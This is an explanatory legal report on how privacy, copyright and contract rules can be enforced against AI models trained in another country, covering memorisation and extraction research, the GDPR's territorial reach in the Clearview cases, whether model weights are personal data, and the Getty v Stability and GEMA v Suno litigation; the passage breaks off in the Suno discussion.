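# Enforcing erasure and use limits on AI models trained in another country

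## The rules on data, and what changes when a model is trained abroad

Companies often train AI models in one country on data from another, and that data comes with rules. Privacy law may entitle people to have their records deleted, copyright law lets authors forbid copying, and a contract can restrict what a buyer does with a dataset. These rules are hard to apply to a trained model because it does not store data the way a database does, and the company that holds it may answer to another country's courts. Most of the rulings and orders on the problem date from 2025 and 2026. In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2025) ordered Alipay's Singapore company to destroy a model it had built on data about users of the Korean payment service Kakao Pay, who had not consented to the transfer.

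### From collection to sale

In a hypothetical case, a newspaper in country A runs a website. Its journalists write the articles, readers post comments under their own names, and the terms of use forbid commercial copying. At this point the newspaper holds the whole dataset in A.

The data can leave A in two ways. The newspaper may send them to a partner, as Kakao Pay did, or a developer (the company that trains a model) may fetch them with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically. Either way, the original stays in A and a second dataset is created in country B. The newspaper can delete its own copy, but it has no access to the one in B and, if a crawler made that copy, may not know it exists.

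The developer then makes more copies. Its engineers strip out menus and duplicates, cut the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), mix it with text from many other sites and store the result in a format the training software can read. In the American lawsuits, developers generally concede this copying and defend it as fair use, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Mark Lemley is a Stanford law professor who has represented AI developers in some of those suits, and Feder Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale. The developer, or the cloud company whose machines it rents, holds all the training copies.

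Training turns the data into weights, the numbers that make up the model. The developer holds both, and what it does next determines how much there is in A for a court or regulator to act on. It may keep the weights on servers in B and answer questions from A over the internet, in which case only prompts and outputs cross the border. It may put a copy of the weights on servers in A, or license the model to a deployer, a company that offers someone else's model in its own service. Or it may publish the weights, making the model open-weight. Anyone can then download and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

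Users in A receive the model's outputs, which might be a summary of a news story or an answer about a person who once commented on it. Services such as ChatGPT add filters to the model, so a user may never receive a passage that the model itself could reproduce.

Other companies may also build derived models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. The fine-tuned model starts from the old weights and can retain what they contain. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes an experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and then got it to produce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of another model, produces a new set of weights, and the company that does it may never have handled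 the newspaper's text. The company holding a model derived from the readers' comments could therefore be a firm in country C that has never dealt with the newspaper, its readers or the first developer.

### What training does to the data

A language model takes a run of tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. During training, a program feeds it a passage and checks the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really comes next. The program computes a penalty, the loss, usually −log *p*. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

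new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Training repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights, across all the training data. The newspaper's text enters the model only through these changes. The trained model runs without the dataset, so the weights stay the same even if the developer deletes every copy of the text.

Nor can anyone simply subtract the newspaper's effect on the weights. The program computed each change from weights that earlier passages had already changed, and later changes depended on it in turn. Lemley and Cooper write that an engineer can point to the particular 1s and 0s that make up an ordinary computer file, but even a model's builders typically do not know which pieces of information it has retained, or where.

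A model is too small to contain exact copies of most of its training data. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that his company had compressed two billion images, totalling a hundred terabytes, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image. But *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) shows a photograph that the same model, Stable Diffusion, reproduced in a grainier and slightly shifted but plainly recognisable form.

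A model has memorised a training example when its weights store the example in a way that lets the model reproduce it closely. The model gives that sequence a far higher probability than the alternatives. Researchers usually detect memorisation through extraction, which means prompting the model until it outputs the sequence. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that every large generative model memorises some of its training data, and that the memorised data is inside the model whether or not a given prompt brings it out.

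How much a model memorises varies widely from one work to the next. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it generated the entire 304-page book with a 99.2% match to the original. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced an invented story. An earlier study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. Duplication in the training data makes memorisation more likely. Published estimates of the memorised share range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, and Lemley and Cooper warn that each depends heavily on the model, the data and the extraction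 method.

A long verbatim match extracted from a model is strong proof that the model memorised the text. Cooper explains that the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, because shorter matches can be stock phrases or come from the prompt. A failed extraction proves little, since another prompt might have worked.

In the *Sandman Slim* test, the invented story named the book's hero, James Stark, though the prompt had not. A model may therefore fail to reproduce a text and still carry facts from it. This matters for privacy because those facts may be what harms a newspaper reader who wants to be forgotten.

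### Who can invoke which rule

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals a right to erasure. A person can require a controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, to erase personal data about them "without undue delay". Britain retained the law as the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). The person needs a ground for the request. *Right of deletion*, published by the Spanish tax office, Agencia Tributaria, lists several, including that the data are no longer necessary for the purpose for which they were collected, or that the person has withdrawn the consent on which the processing depended. The exceptions include freedom of expression, which a newspaper would plead for its articles.

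If a reader asks the newspaper to delete a comment and has a valid ground for erasure, the newspaper must delete it and take reasonable steps to tell other controllers who are processing it, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. What counts as reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. A newspaper that cannot identify the crawlers that visited its site can notify few controllers. The reader can also write to the developer in B, which is a controller of its own copy if the GDPR applies to it.

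Purpose limitation bars an organisation from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected them. The reader posted a comment to argue about the news, and training a commercial model is a different activity, though it is debatable whether the two purposes are incompatible. Individuals can complain of a breach, but the main enforcer is the supervisory authority, the public body in charge of data protection, which can investigate without a complaint. The PIPC, for example, opened its Alipay investigation after press reports.

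Copyright and licence terms both serve the owner of the material, and lawyers often plead them together, but they bind different people. Copyright applies to anybody who copies without permission or a legal exception. A licence, or a website's terms of use, binds only someone who agreed to it. The newspaper could sue a developer that had accepted its terms, but it would have no contract claim against another firm that later bought the dataset from that developer. However, a contract can forbid uses that copyright would allow, and it can cover material that copyright does not protect, such as bare facts.

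### Three meanings of jurisdiction

Whichever rule applies, the developer will probably respond first that it trained the model in another country. Lawyers treat this as a question of jurisdiction. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, a commentary on an influential American summary of the law, distinguishes three kinds of jurisdiction: a state's power to make law for persons, property or conduct, its courts' power to apply law to the parties before them, and its power to compel compliance.

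International law accepts that a state may make rules for conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home, a principle set out in *Territorial Principle*, part of an open legal casebook on H2O. Country A can therefore pass a statute that covers training in B if the effects in A are serious enough. How strong the link must be is unsettled. Ryngaert, for example, doubts that every territorial link is enough, and asks whether merely routing a dollar payment through an American bank should bring it under American law. A similar question could be asked about a crawler that spends a few seconds on a server in A.

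A court can have the power to hear a case before deciding whether the statute applies. Canadian news publishers, including the Toronto Star, sued OpenAI in Ontario for breach of copyright and of their websites' terms of use. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), OpenAI replied that the crawling and training had taken place outside the province. In November 2025 the court nonetheless took the case against six OpenAI companies and dismissed it against four others, but left open whether Canada's Copyright Act covers the conduct. OpenAI appealed. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) thinks even this limited ruling is vulnerable, because the judge relied on purely online activity to find that OpenAI did business in Ontario, while later decisions of Canada's Supreme Court require a physical presence.

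The Delhi High Court considered a similar suit by the Indian news agency ANI in July 2026. According to the law firm AZB & Partners (2026), it too separated the two questions, and it took jurisdiction because ANI has its office in Delhi and OpenAI serves users there. But the court found, in an interim ruling, that using ANI's articles to train ChatGPT did not infringe copyright, according to the IP Helpdesk's *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI's Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* (2026).

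A state can often apply its laws to acts committed abroad, but its power to enforce them normally stops at its border. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the police arrested the French officer of the watch, and France objected that Turkey had no right to try him. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, but has wide freedom to apply its laws, and open its courts, to acts committed abroad. Turkey was therefore entitled to prosecute the officer, and it was able to do so because he had come ashore.

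A developer that keeps its staff, servers and money in B is outside the direct reach of courts in other countries. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Munich court forbade the American company Suno to copy certain songs for training inside the United States. German bailiffs cannot enforce that order there. A court can still put pressure on a company through whatever the company has within the court's reach. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2019 that a national court may order Facebook to remove a post worldwide, so long as the order stays within international law, and European courts could enforce such an order against Facebook's Irish subsidiary.

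The developer may also have conflicting legal duties at home. In the ANI case, OpenAI argued that an order to delete training data would conflict with its obligations under American law, according to a Reuters report cited in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI disputes Indian court's demand to erase ChatGPT data*.

### What an enforcer has to do

An individual, regulator or copyright owner in A who wants to enforce a rule against a model in B has to do six things, in roughly this order. Succeeding at one does not guarantee success at the next.

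1. Show that the law applies to what the developer did. The arguments differ for data protection, copyright and contract, and so do the answers.
2. Show that the developer used the data in question. Developers seldom publish their training sets, so the evidence may have to come from tests on the model's outputs.
3. Obtain the developer's records. These are in B, where the law may forbid the company to hand them to a foreign court or authority.
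4. Have the data removed. Deleting the dataset is the easy part; the weights need retraining, some cheaper alteration, or destruction.
5. Check the removal, on weights that the developer controls and that the enforcer may never have seen.
6. Make the order effective against a company that may own nothing in A, whether by collecting a fine, by persuading B's courts to help, or by shutting the model out of A's market.

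## When data protection law reaches a developer abroad

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it has an establishment in the EU and handles the data in the context of that establishment's activities, if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, or if it monitors their behaviour there. Britain kept the same tests after Brexit, with the UK in place of the EU. A developer that meets none of these tests has no direct obligations to the newspaper's readers under the GDPR, even if it holds all their comments.

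The GDPR looks at a foreign company's dealings with people in the EU, whatever their nationality, and not at where its data came from. The 1995 directive it replaced could reach a foreign company that used equipment in the EU, and a regulator might have argued that a crawler reading a server in Paris did so, but the GDPR dropped that rule.

The UK's Upper Tribunal applied these tests in detail on appeal in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), which considered the UK regulator's power over an American face-search company. The case concerns a searchable database, not a language model, so it applies to most AI developers only by analogy.

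### An office or a customer in Europe

A stable office with a few staff is enough to count as an establishment, whatever its legal form. The processing may take place anywhere, so long as it is connected with what the office does. Google's Spanish subsidiary sold advertising while its American parent ran the search engine. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice found the two activities inextricably linked, and so applied Spanish data protection law to the search engine. A developer that trains models in California and sells subscriptions through a Dublin office would have trouble keeping the training outside the GDPR.

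A company with no European presence comes under EU data protection law if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they pay. Having a website that Europeans can open is not enough. Regulators look for signs that the company meant to serve them, such as prices in euros or advertising aimed at them. A chatbot that answers in Polish is weak evidence, since most large models do so whether or not the developer wants customers in Poland. Taking payments from Polish customers is much stronger evidence.

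A developer that scrapes European pages but sells nothing in Europe meets neither test. A developer that offers a chatbot there comes under the GDPR for its users' accounts and conversations. Whether the GDPR also covers the training data is harder to settle, because most of the people in the data are not customers. For example, someone who commented on a news story in 2015 may never have used the chatbot.

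The processing must be "related to" the offer. In *Soriano v Forensic News*, a 2021 claim against an American news site, Lord Justice Warby of the English Court of Appeal assumed that the people whose data a company processes need not be the people it offers a service to, provided the two activities are connected. But he noted that nobody had argued otherwise, so the point is still open. A developer could cite the words "such data subjects" in Article 3(2)(a) to argue that they must be the same people.

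The connection looks close, since the training produces the chatbot. The developer's better defence is probably timing. If it finished training two years before it took its first European customer, it can argue that the scraping was not related to any European offer, because none existed yet. That defence does not cover storing and running the weights to serve Europeans after the launch. If the weights contain personal data, running them is new processing, and the GDPR covers it.

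### What counts as monitoring

A developer with no European office or customers can still come under the law by monitoring people's behaviour in the EU or the UK. Clearview is the main test of how far this rule extends. It is a Delaware company that sells police forces and security agencies a search engine for faces. Its crawlers copy photographs from public web pages, along with captions, links and profile names. An algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system stores similar faces close together. A client uploads a photograph and gets back up to 120 similar ones with their sources. By October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images.

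In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7,552,800. It also ordered the company to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). Clearview had no office in Britain. It had let some British clients try the service in 2019 and 2020, but the ICO did not pursue that point at the first hearing, and the case depended on monitoring.

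Clearview argued that collecting and sorting pictures is not monitoring, because nobody at the company looks at them. The ICO's barrister replied that a hotel with a camera recording in its lobby monitors its guests even if no one ever plays the tape, and the tribunal agreed. It held that monitoring includes automated collection, sorting and storage of data with a view to later profiling, even if somebody else does the profiling. Monitoring does not require a human watcher or any analysis beyond automated sorting.

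The evidence included Clearview's pictures of one man. Some showed him with the same child over time. Others showed him drinking, performing music, holding a pile of dollar bills and carrying a handgun, and more than one was a police mugshot. All of them were searchable in Clearview's system before any client asked about him.

But the judges thought it unlikely that merely gathering data about people's behaviour, for example by scraping, would count as monitoring. Clearview had gone further by sorting the data by person for clients who wanted to learn about particular people.

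On the tribunal's reasoning, data protection law probably doesn't reach an ordinary language-model developer abroad. Its crawler may copy just as much about the newspaper's readers, but the developer stores the text by document, cuts it into tokens and never brings together what any one reader wrote. The developer's purpose is to predict text, and the tribunal gave a good deal of weight to the purpose of the processing.

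The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national supervisory authorities, warns in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that people could use a model to identify anonymous writers or build profiles, especially if the model can search the web. If "potential subsequent use" counts, as it did for Clearview, a developer that knows of such uses is in a weaker position against a regulator.

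The tribunal also gave an alternative reason. Even if Clearview did no monitoring, its clients did, and Clearview's processing was "related to" their monitoring. Clearview said it could not know what clients did with the results, but the judges pointed to marketing material that promoted the service for learning about people as well as identifying them. On this reasoning, a developer that sells its model for vetting job applicants or tracking suspects could come under the GDPR through its customers, even if it never profiles anyone itself. A developer of a general-purpose assistant would be much harder to reach this way, since few of its customers use the assistant for such purposes and the link between the training data and any one profile is loose.

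Two of the tribunal's smaller findings would help an enforcer. It accepted that a database so large must include people in the UK, without proof about any named person. It also found that the law applies to any amount of monitoring. A company that monitors very few UK residents therefore cannot argue on that ground that the regulator lacks power over it, though it can argue that a fine is disproportionate.

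### Work for foreign governments

Clearview had won the first round on a different argument, that its activity was "outside the scope of Union law" and therefore excluded from the GDPR. In *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal held that this exclusion covered the company because its clients used the service for law enforcement and national security abroad. The tribunal also found that the processing was related to monitoring, so Clearview won on the exclusion alone.

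The Upper Tribunal held instead that the exclusion only separates the EU's powers from those that member states have kept, such as national security, and does not concern foreign states. International law protects foreign governments separately, and both sides agreed that the ICO could not regulate those governments' own processing. A private company can share in that protection if it acts as a state's agent or exercises sovereign authority. Clearview did not claim to do either. It sold a commercial service and stressed its independence from its clients.

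Clearview's barrister argued instead that regulating the company would indirectly regulate those governments, since a client's upload and Clearview's search were "two sides of the same coin". The judges treated these as separate, successive tasks and pointed out that Clearview had collected and sorted the faces long before any client uploaded a picture. A company that trains a model on scraped data and then sells it to a foreign defence ministry is in much the same position, unless it can show that it trained the model as the ministry's agent.

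Clearview also argued that any law reaching abroad should be read as narrowly as possible. The tribunal rejected this because Article 3(2)(b) expressly covers companies abroad, and it applied the ordinary rules of interpretation. Clearview's barrister had conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" on an ordinary reading of "related to".

### Did the tribunal reinstate the fine?

The Upper Tribunal set aside the 2023 decision on Clearview AI and sent the case to a new First-tier panel, which must hear Clearview's appeal on the basis that the ICO had jurisdiction to issue the fine and the order. Some press reports, including Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*, wrongly said that the tribunal had reinstated the fine. No tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke the law, and the judges expressly left the new panel to decide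 whether there should be a penalty and how large it should be.

The later hearing has been delayed by Clearview's appeal. Clearview got permission to go to the Court of Appeal in December 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). Crane (2026) announced the hearing in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, and the court sat from 19 to 21 October 2026. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026.

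Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes the grounds of appeal, drawing on the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO in the case. Clearview disputes that it monitors anyone, that its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, and that the GDPR covers services to foreign states. If the court agrees with the ICO that Clearview itself monitors people, the appeal fails and the other two questions no longer matter. The worst result for AI developers would be a ruling that upholds both of the Upper Tribunal's reasons, since the second could reach companies that do not sort data by person. Besides the fine, Clearview faces a deletion order that it argues could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

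### Rules that travel with exported data

The GDPR also regulates transfers of personal data abroad, and these rules do not depend on Article 3. An organisation in the EU that sends personal data to a country outside it must make sure the data stay protected. It needs no special contract if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate. Otherwise, it usually relies on the Commission's standard contractual clauses, last revised in 2021, whose protections the parties may not weaken. The Commission wrote the clauses for recipients that are not directly subject to the GDPR.

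Suppose the newspaper sends its comment archive to a media-analysis company in B and the two sign the version for independent controllers. The contract then binds the recipient in several ways:

- It may use the data only for the purposes listed in an annex. The exceptions are narrow: the person's consent, legal claims and the protection of someone's life. This is stricter than the GDPR itself, which tolerates any compatible purpose. If the annex says "analysis of reader opinion", training a chatbot is a breach.
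- It must erase or anonymise the data, backups included, once it no longer needs them for that purpose. If the newspaper ends the contract because of a breach, the recipient must return or delete everything, copies included, and certify that it has done so.
- It may not pass the data to another company outside the EU unless that company accepts the clauses or gives equivalent protection, or another narrow exception applies.
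- It must answer to the newspaper's supervisory authority.

The readers did not sign the contract, but they can enforce most of it because the clauses make them third-party beneficiaries. They can sue the newspaper, the recipient or both in the member state where they live, and the contract must choose the law of a member state that recognises third-party beneficiary rights. The defendant has agreed to that court and governing law, so a reader is in a much stronger position than she would be under Article 3 against a developer that denies being covered. She would still have to enforce the judgment in B.

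None of this applies to a developer that fetches the comments with its own crawler, because it has signed nothing and the newspaper has sent it nothing. In 2003 the Court of Justice considered the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a home page. It held that loading data onto a page hosted in the EU was not a transfer to another country, even though people anywhere could read it. A developer that scrapes the data may therefore have none of the strict duties it would take on by asking for them and signing a contract. But a scraping firm based in the EU that sells its dataset to a developer in B is an exporter like any other, and needs the clauses, or another safeguard, for the sale.

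### Are the weights personal data?

Both routes apply only to personal data, and so do the clauses on deletion. If a trained model's weights contain no personal data, a regulator can have the dataset deleted but has no obvious legal power over the model.

In July 2024 the data protection authority of Hamburg took the position that large language models contain no personal data. In its view, a model holds fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them, which are not linked to a particular person the way a name in a file or a customer number is. The authority concluded that storing a model is not processing personal data, so people can exercise their rights over the prompts and outputs of a service built on the model, but not over the model itself. It also said that a developer can be punished for training a model unlawfully, but that a company that later uses the model is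 not responsible for that breach. The authority acknowledged that researchers had extracted personal data from models, but argued that extraction usually takes disproportionate effort and that one successful attack does not prove that the model as a whole stores data about people.

The EDPB (2024) disagreed that December in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested, saying that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that supervisory authorities must judge each case. According to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into it, or extract their data through queries. The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer has to supply the evidence, such as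 what it filtered out before training and how the model withstood extraction attacks. If its records do not support its claim, the authority can treat that as a breach in itself. This helps an authority that cannot inspect the model.

The extraction experiments support the EDPB's position. It is hard to argue that weights hold only statistical relationships when a short prompt can make a model reproduce a whole novel. But Hamburg's position is more plausible for ordinary people. A model is likely to have memorised facts about a politician who appears in thousands of documents, and unlikely to have memorised one comment under a local news story. The politician's data may be enough to stop the whole model from being anonymous, but that does not give the commenter a claim against the weights, because her right to erasure covers only data about her.

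A later ruling, *EDPS v SRB* (2025), makes the question harder because the Court of Justice accepted that whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the board has since taken the same view in draft guidelines, so one dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. Applied to models, this could mean that weights are personal data for the developer, which has the training set and the skills to run an extraction attack, but anonymous for a small firm that only offers the model to its customers. An enforcer might have to prove separately, for each company that holds a copy, that the weights are personal data.

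### What a regulator can do about an unlawfully trained model

Opinion 28/2024 also deals with models whose developers had no right to use the data. It distinguishes three cases.

In the simplest case, a developer trains a model unlawfully, the weights retain personal data, and the developer uses the model itself. Whether the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of that use depends on the circumstances, particularly whether training and use are really separate purposes.

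If the weights retain personal data but another company deploys the model, that company is responsible for its own processing. Before it starts, it should check whether the developer trained the model unlawfully, including by looking for published findings by courts or regulators. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* (2026) warns that deployers who skip such checks risk enforcement. This matters to an enforcer facing a developer in B because the deployer may well be a company in A.

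In the third case, the model is truly anonymous by the time anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, even though the training was unlawful, but it still covers any new personal data that users type in. A developer therefore has a strong reason to claim anonymity, because if the claim succeeds, a model built on unlawfully collected data can still be used.

A supervisory authority may impose a fine, temporarily ban processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is not possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. Any order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether the developer could fix the violation by retraining. The opinion is guidance and does not bind courts, but it gives regulators written support for ordering a model's deletion.

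### Erasure and the 2026 scraping guidelines

If the GDPR applies to the developer, a reader who wants her comments erased from the training data needs one of the grounds in Article 17. She cannot rely on withdrawing consent, because she never gave the developer any. Developers usually claim a "legitimate interest" in scraping, a legal basis that is valid only if people's own interests do not outweigh it. The reader can object on grounds relating to her particular situation, and the developer must then erase the data unless it shows compelling grounds to keep them. She can also argue that the scraping was unlawful from the start.

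The EDPB's scraping guidelines help mostly with the claim of unlawfulness. The board adopted them as a draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. Under the draft, developers should leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping, for instance through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. The absence of such a file does not count as consent. In one example, a platform blocks crawlers and tells its users that it does not allow AI training on their data. Those users cannot reasonably expect anyone to train on it, which counts against the developer when a regulator weighs the developer's interests against theirs. In another example, the developer uses only freely accessible text that people had plainly made public, respects copyright opt-outs, limits memorisation and names its sources. The board thinks that this developer will generally pass this test. The strength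 of the newspaper readers' case may therefore depend on the newspaper's technical settings, which they do not control.

The guidelines also treat a company that scrapes a dataset and a developer that later trains on it as separately responsible for their own processing. A developer therefore cannot meet an erasure request by referring the person to the firm that sold it the data.

The board acknowledges that "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" once training is over. Its most detailed advice concerns sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, that a developer has collected by accident. The developer should delete this data from the dataset immediately on finding it, or when the person concerned makes a plausible request. If the data appears in the model's output, the developer should block it at once with filters and, in the longer term, consider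 unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

This is hard to reconcile with Article 17, which has no exception for developers that find erasure too difficult. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the whole document, arguing that the board admits models cannot easily unlearn but does not always adjust its requirements accordingly. Until a court rules, developers will probably treat a filter as enough.

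A developer may also argue that a filter for European users is enough. In a 2019 case between Google and the French regulator, the Court of Justice held that a search engine required to remove links to a person's data did not have to remove them from its versions outside the EU, although the EU could have legislated for that. Like a search engine, a developer can filter by country, but it has a single set of weights, so complying with an order to remove data from them would change the model for everyone. The developer therefore has a reason to offer the filter and resist changing the weights.

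The guidelines do not discuss Article 3 or transfers abroad. They cover what a developer should do once the GDPR applies to it, and they do not change the legal position of a company in B that has no European customers.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would not change that, because it leaves Articles 3 and 17 unchanged. It would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object. If sensitive data remained in a model despite precautions and removing them took disproportionate effort, the developer could block the outputs instead. The package would also amend the definition of personal data so that the same information could be personal for one holder and not for another, a view the courts have already partly accepted. It had not become law when the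 EDPB adopted its drafts in July 2026, and the scraping guidelines apply the existing rules on legitimate interests and sensitive data.

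## Copyright claims against models trained in another country

The newspaper has a claim separate from its readers' claims because it owns the copyright in its articles. It does not have to prove that the weights identify anybody. But copyright has no equivalent of Article 3 of the GDPR, which covers a foreign company once it seeks customers in the EU. Courts in copyright cases usually ask where the copying took place.

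### Why the place of copying matters

An author has a separate copyright in each country. The Berne Convention, an 1886 treaty that nearly every country has joined, obliges each member to protect foreign authors as it protects its own. Only an act in Britain can infringe the British copyright in a photograph, and if somebody copies the same photograph in California, American law decides whether that was allowed. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, which determines the law that governs a civil wrong, courts likewise apply the law of the country for which the owner claims protection.

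A developer that crawls the newspaper's website makes the first lasting copy, and all later copies, in B. The newspaper's claim therefore falls under B's law, and its chance of success depends on what copying that law allows.

If B is the United States, the developer will plead fair use. American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it turns the work into something new; the nature of the work; how much of it was used; and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted this defence for training language models on books, in *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*. The plaintiffs in both cases had not shown that the model reproduced their books in its outputs. The *Bartz* judge did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of pirated copies, and the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle, according to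 the trade site PPC Land.

A developer that copied the articles inside the EU would probably rely on the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* quotes the directive's definition of such mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. The exception lets anyone, including a commercial company, copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The exception predates ChatGPT, and lawyers still argue over how far it covers generative models. Britain has a narrower exception, limited to non-commercial research.

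So a developer that wants to use the newspaper's articles despite an opt-out has a good reason to train in a country where the opt-out has no legal force. Copyright owners have argued in court that the finished model is an illegal import, or that a court at home can judge the foreign training itself. The EU has meanwhile attached a copyright condition to the sale of models in Europe.

### The model as an illegal import

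The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the English High Court in 2023. It alleged that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train the model. Nobody doubted the court's power over a British company, but Getty found no evidence that anyone had trained or developed Stable Diffusion in Britain, and it dropped the training claim during the trial in 2025. It also dropped its copyright claim over the images the model generated, after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

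Getty was left with a claim for secondary infringement. Under section 22 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person infringes copyright by importing "an infringing copy of the work" without the owner's licence, except for private and domestic use. Section 23 covers people who possess such a copy in the course of a business, sell it, hire it out or distribute it. Under both sections, the owner must prove that the person knew, or had reason to believe, that the copy was infringing. Parliament aimed these sections at traders in pirated goods, such as a shop that imports bootleg records pressed abroad.

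Under section 27 of the Act, an imported article is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". The court applies British law as if the article had been made in Britain. Getty argued that this covered Stable Diffusion because making the weights had involved copying its photographs, which would have been an infringement in Britain. On this argument, the weights were an infringing copy when they were imported, whether or not they still contained any of the photographs.

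In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Stability's argument that an "article" must be a physical object, and held that an electronic copy can qualify. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it contains the work or has contained it at some time. Training on Getty's photographs had altered the weights, but the weights had never stored the photographs. On her reading, the model resembles a student's notes on an illegally photocopied textbook, which are not themselves a copy of the book.

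The dispute is about the words "its making". Getty reads them as including all the copying a developer does while building a model. Because the British exception for text and data mining does not cover commercial use, almost any commercial model trained on unlicensed work would then be an infringing copy once it reached Britain. Under the judge's reading, the copyright owner has to show that the weights contain the work. According to *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the Court of Appeal was to hear Getty's appeal on 10 November 2026. No judgment had appeared by early December.

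Even if the appeal fails, another copyright owner could win under the judge's test. Getty did not argue that the weights stored its photographs, but researchers have made Stable Diffusion reproduce a recognisable training photograph, the one in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*. A photographer who could do the same with her own picture would have a much stronger argument that the weights contain a copy. Simmons & Simmons expect such cases to depend heavily on the particular model and the expert evidence about it.

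The import route also works only if the weights enter Britain. A developer that keeps them on servers in Virginia and answers British users over the internet imports nothing. Open-weight models do enter the country, but when a hobbyist in Leeds downloads one from a foreign website, the hobbyist is arguably the importer, and section 22 exempts imports for private use. The easiest target is a company that runs a downloaded model on British servers as part of its business. It could argue that it had no reason to think the weights were infringing, but that becomes harder to maintain once the copyright owner has sent it evidence.

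### A German court rules on American training

On 21 January 2025, the German music collecting society GEMA sued the American company Suno in the Munich Regional Court. GEMA licenses music on behalf of more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers. Suno's software generates complete songs from written prompts. The case concerned six well-known works: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Big in Japan", "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young", "Rasputin" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5".

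Suno accepted that it had trained its model on all six songs in the United States without a licence. It had taken the recordings from YouTube by stream-ripping, or saving a stream as a permanent file. To do this, it had bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", which keeps changing the hidden address of each media file. Suno denied that the model contained the songs, blamed GEMA's prompts for any similarity, pleaded fair use and argued that a German court had no right to decide that question.

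The court disagreed on the last point because GEMA is a collecting society. Section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act allows such a society to bring its claims against one infringer together in one court. The judges read the section as covering related infringements abroad, so they took jurisdiction over the training in America. Bristows note that this reading does not help other rightsholders, such as publishers and record labels. The newspaper could not sue in Munich over American training on this basis. Its journalists might benefit if a collecting society for written works took up their case.

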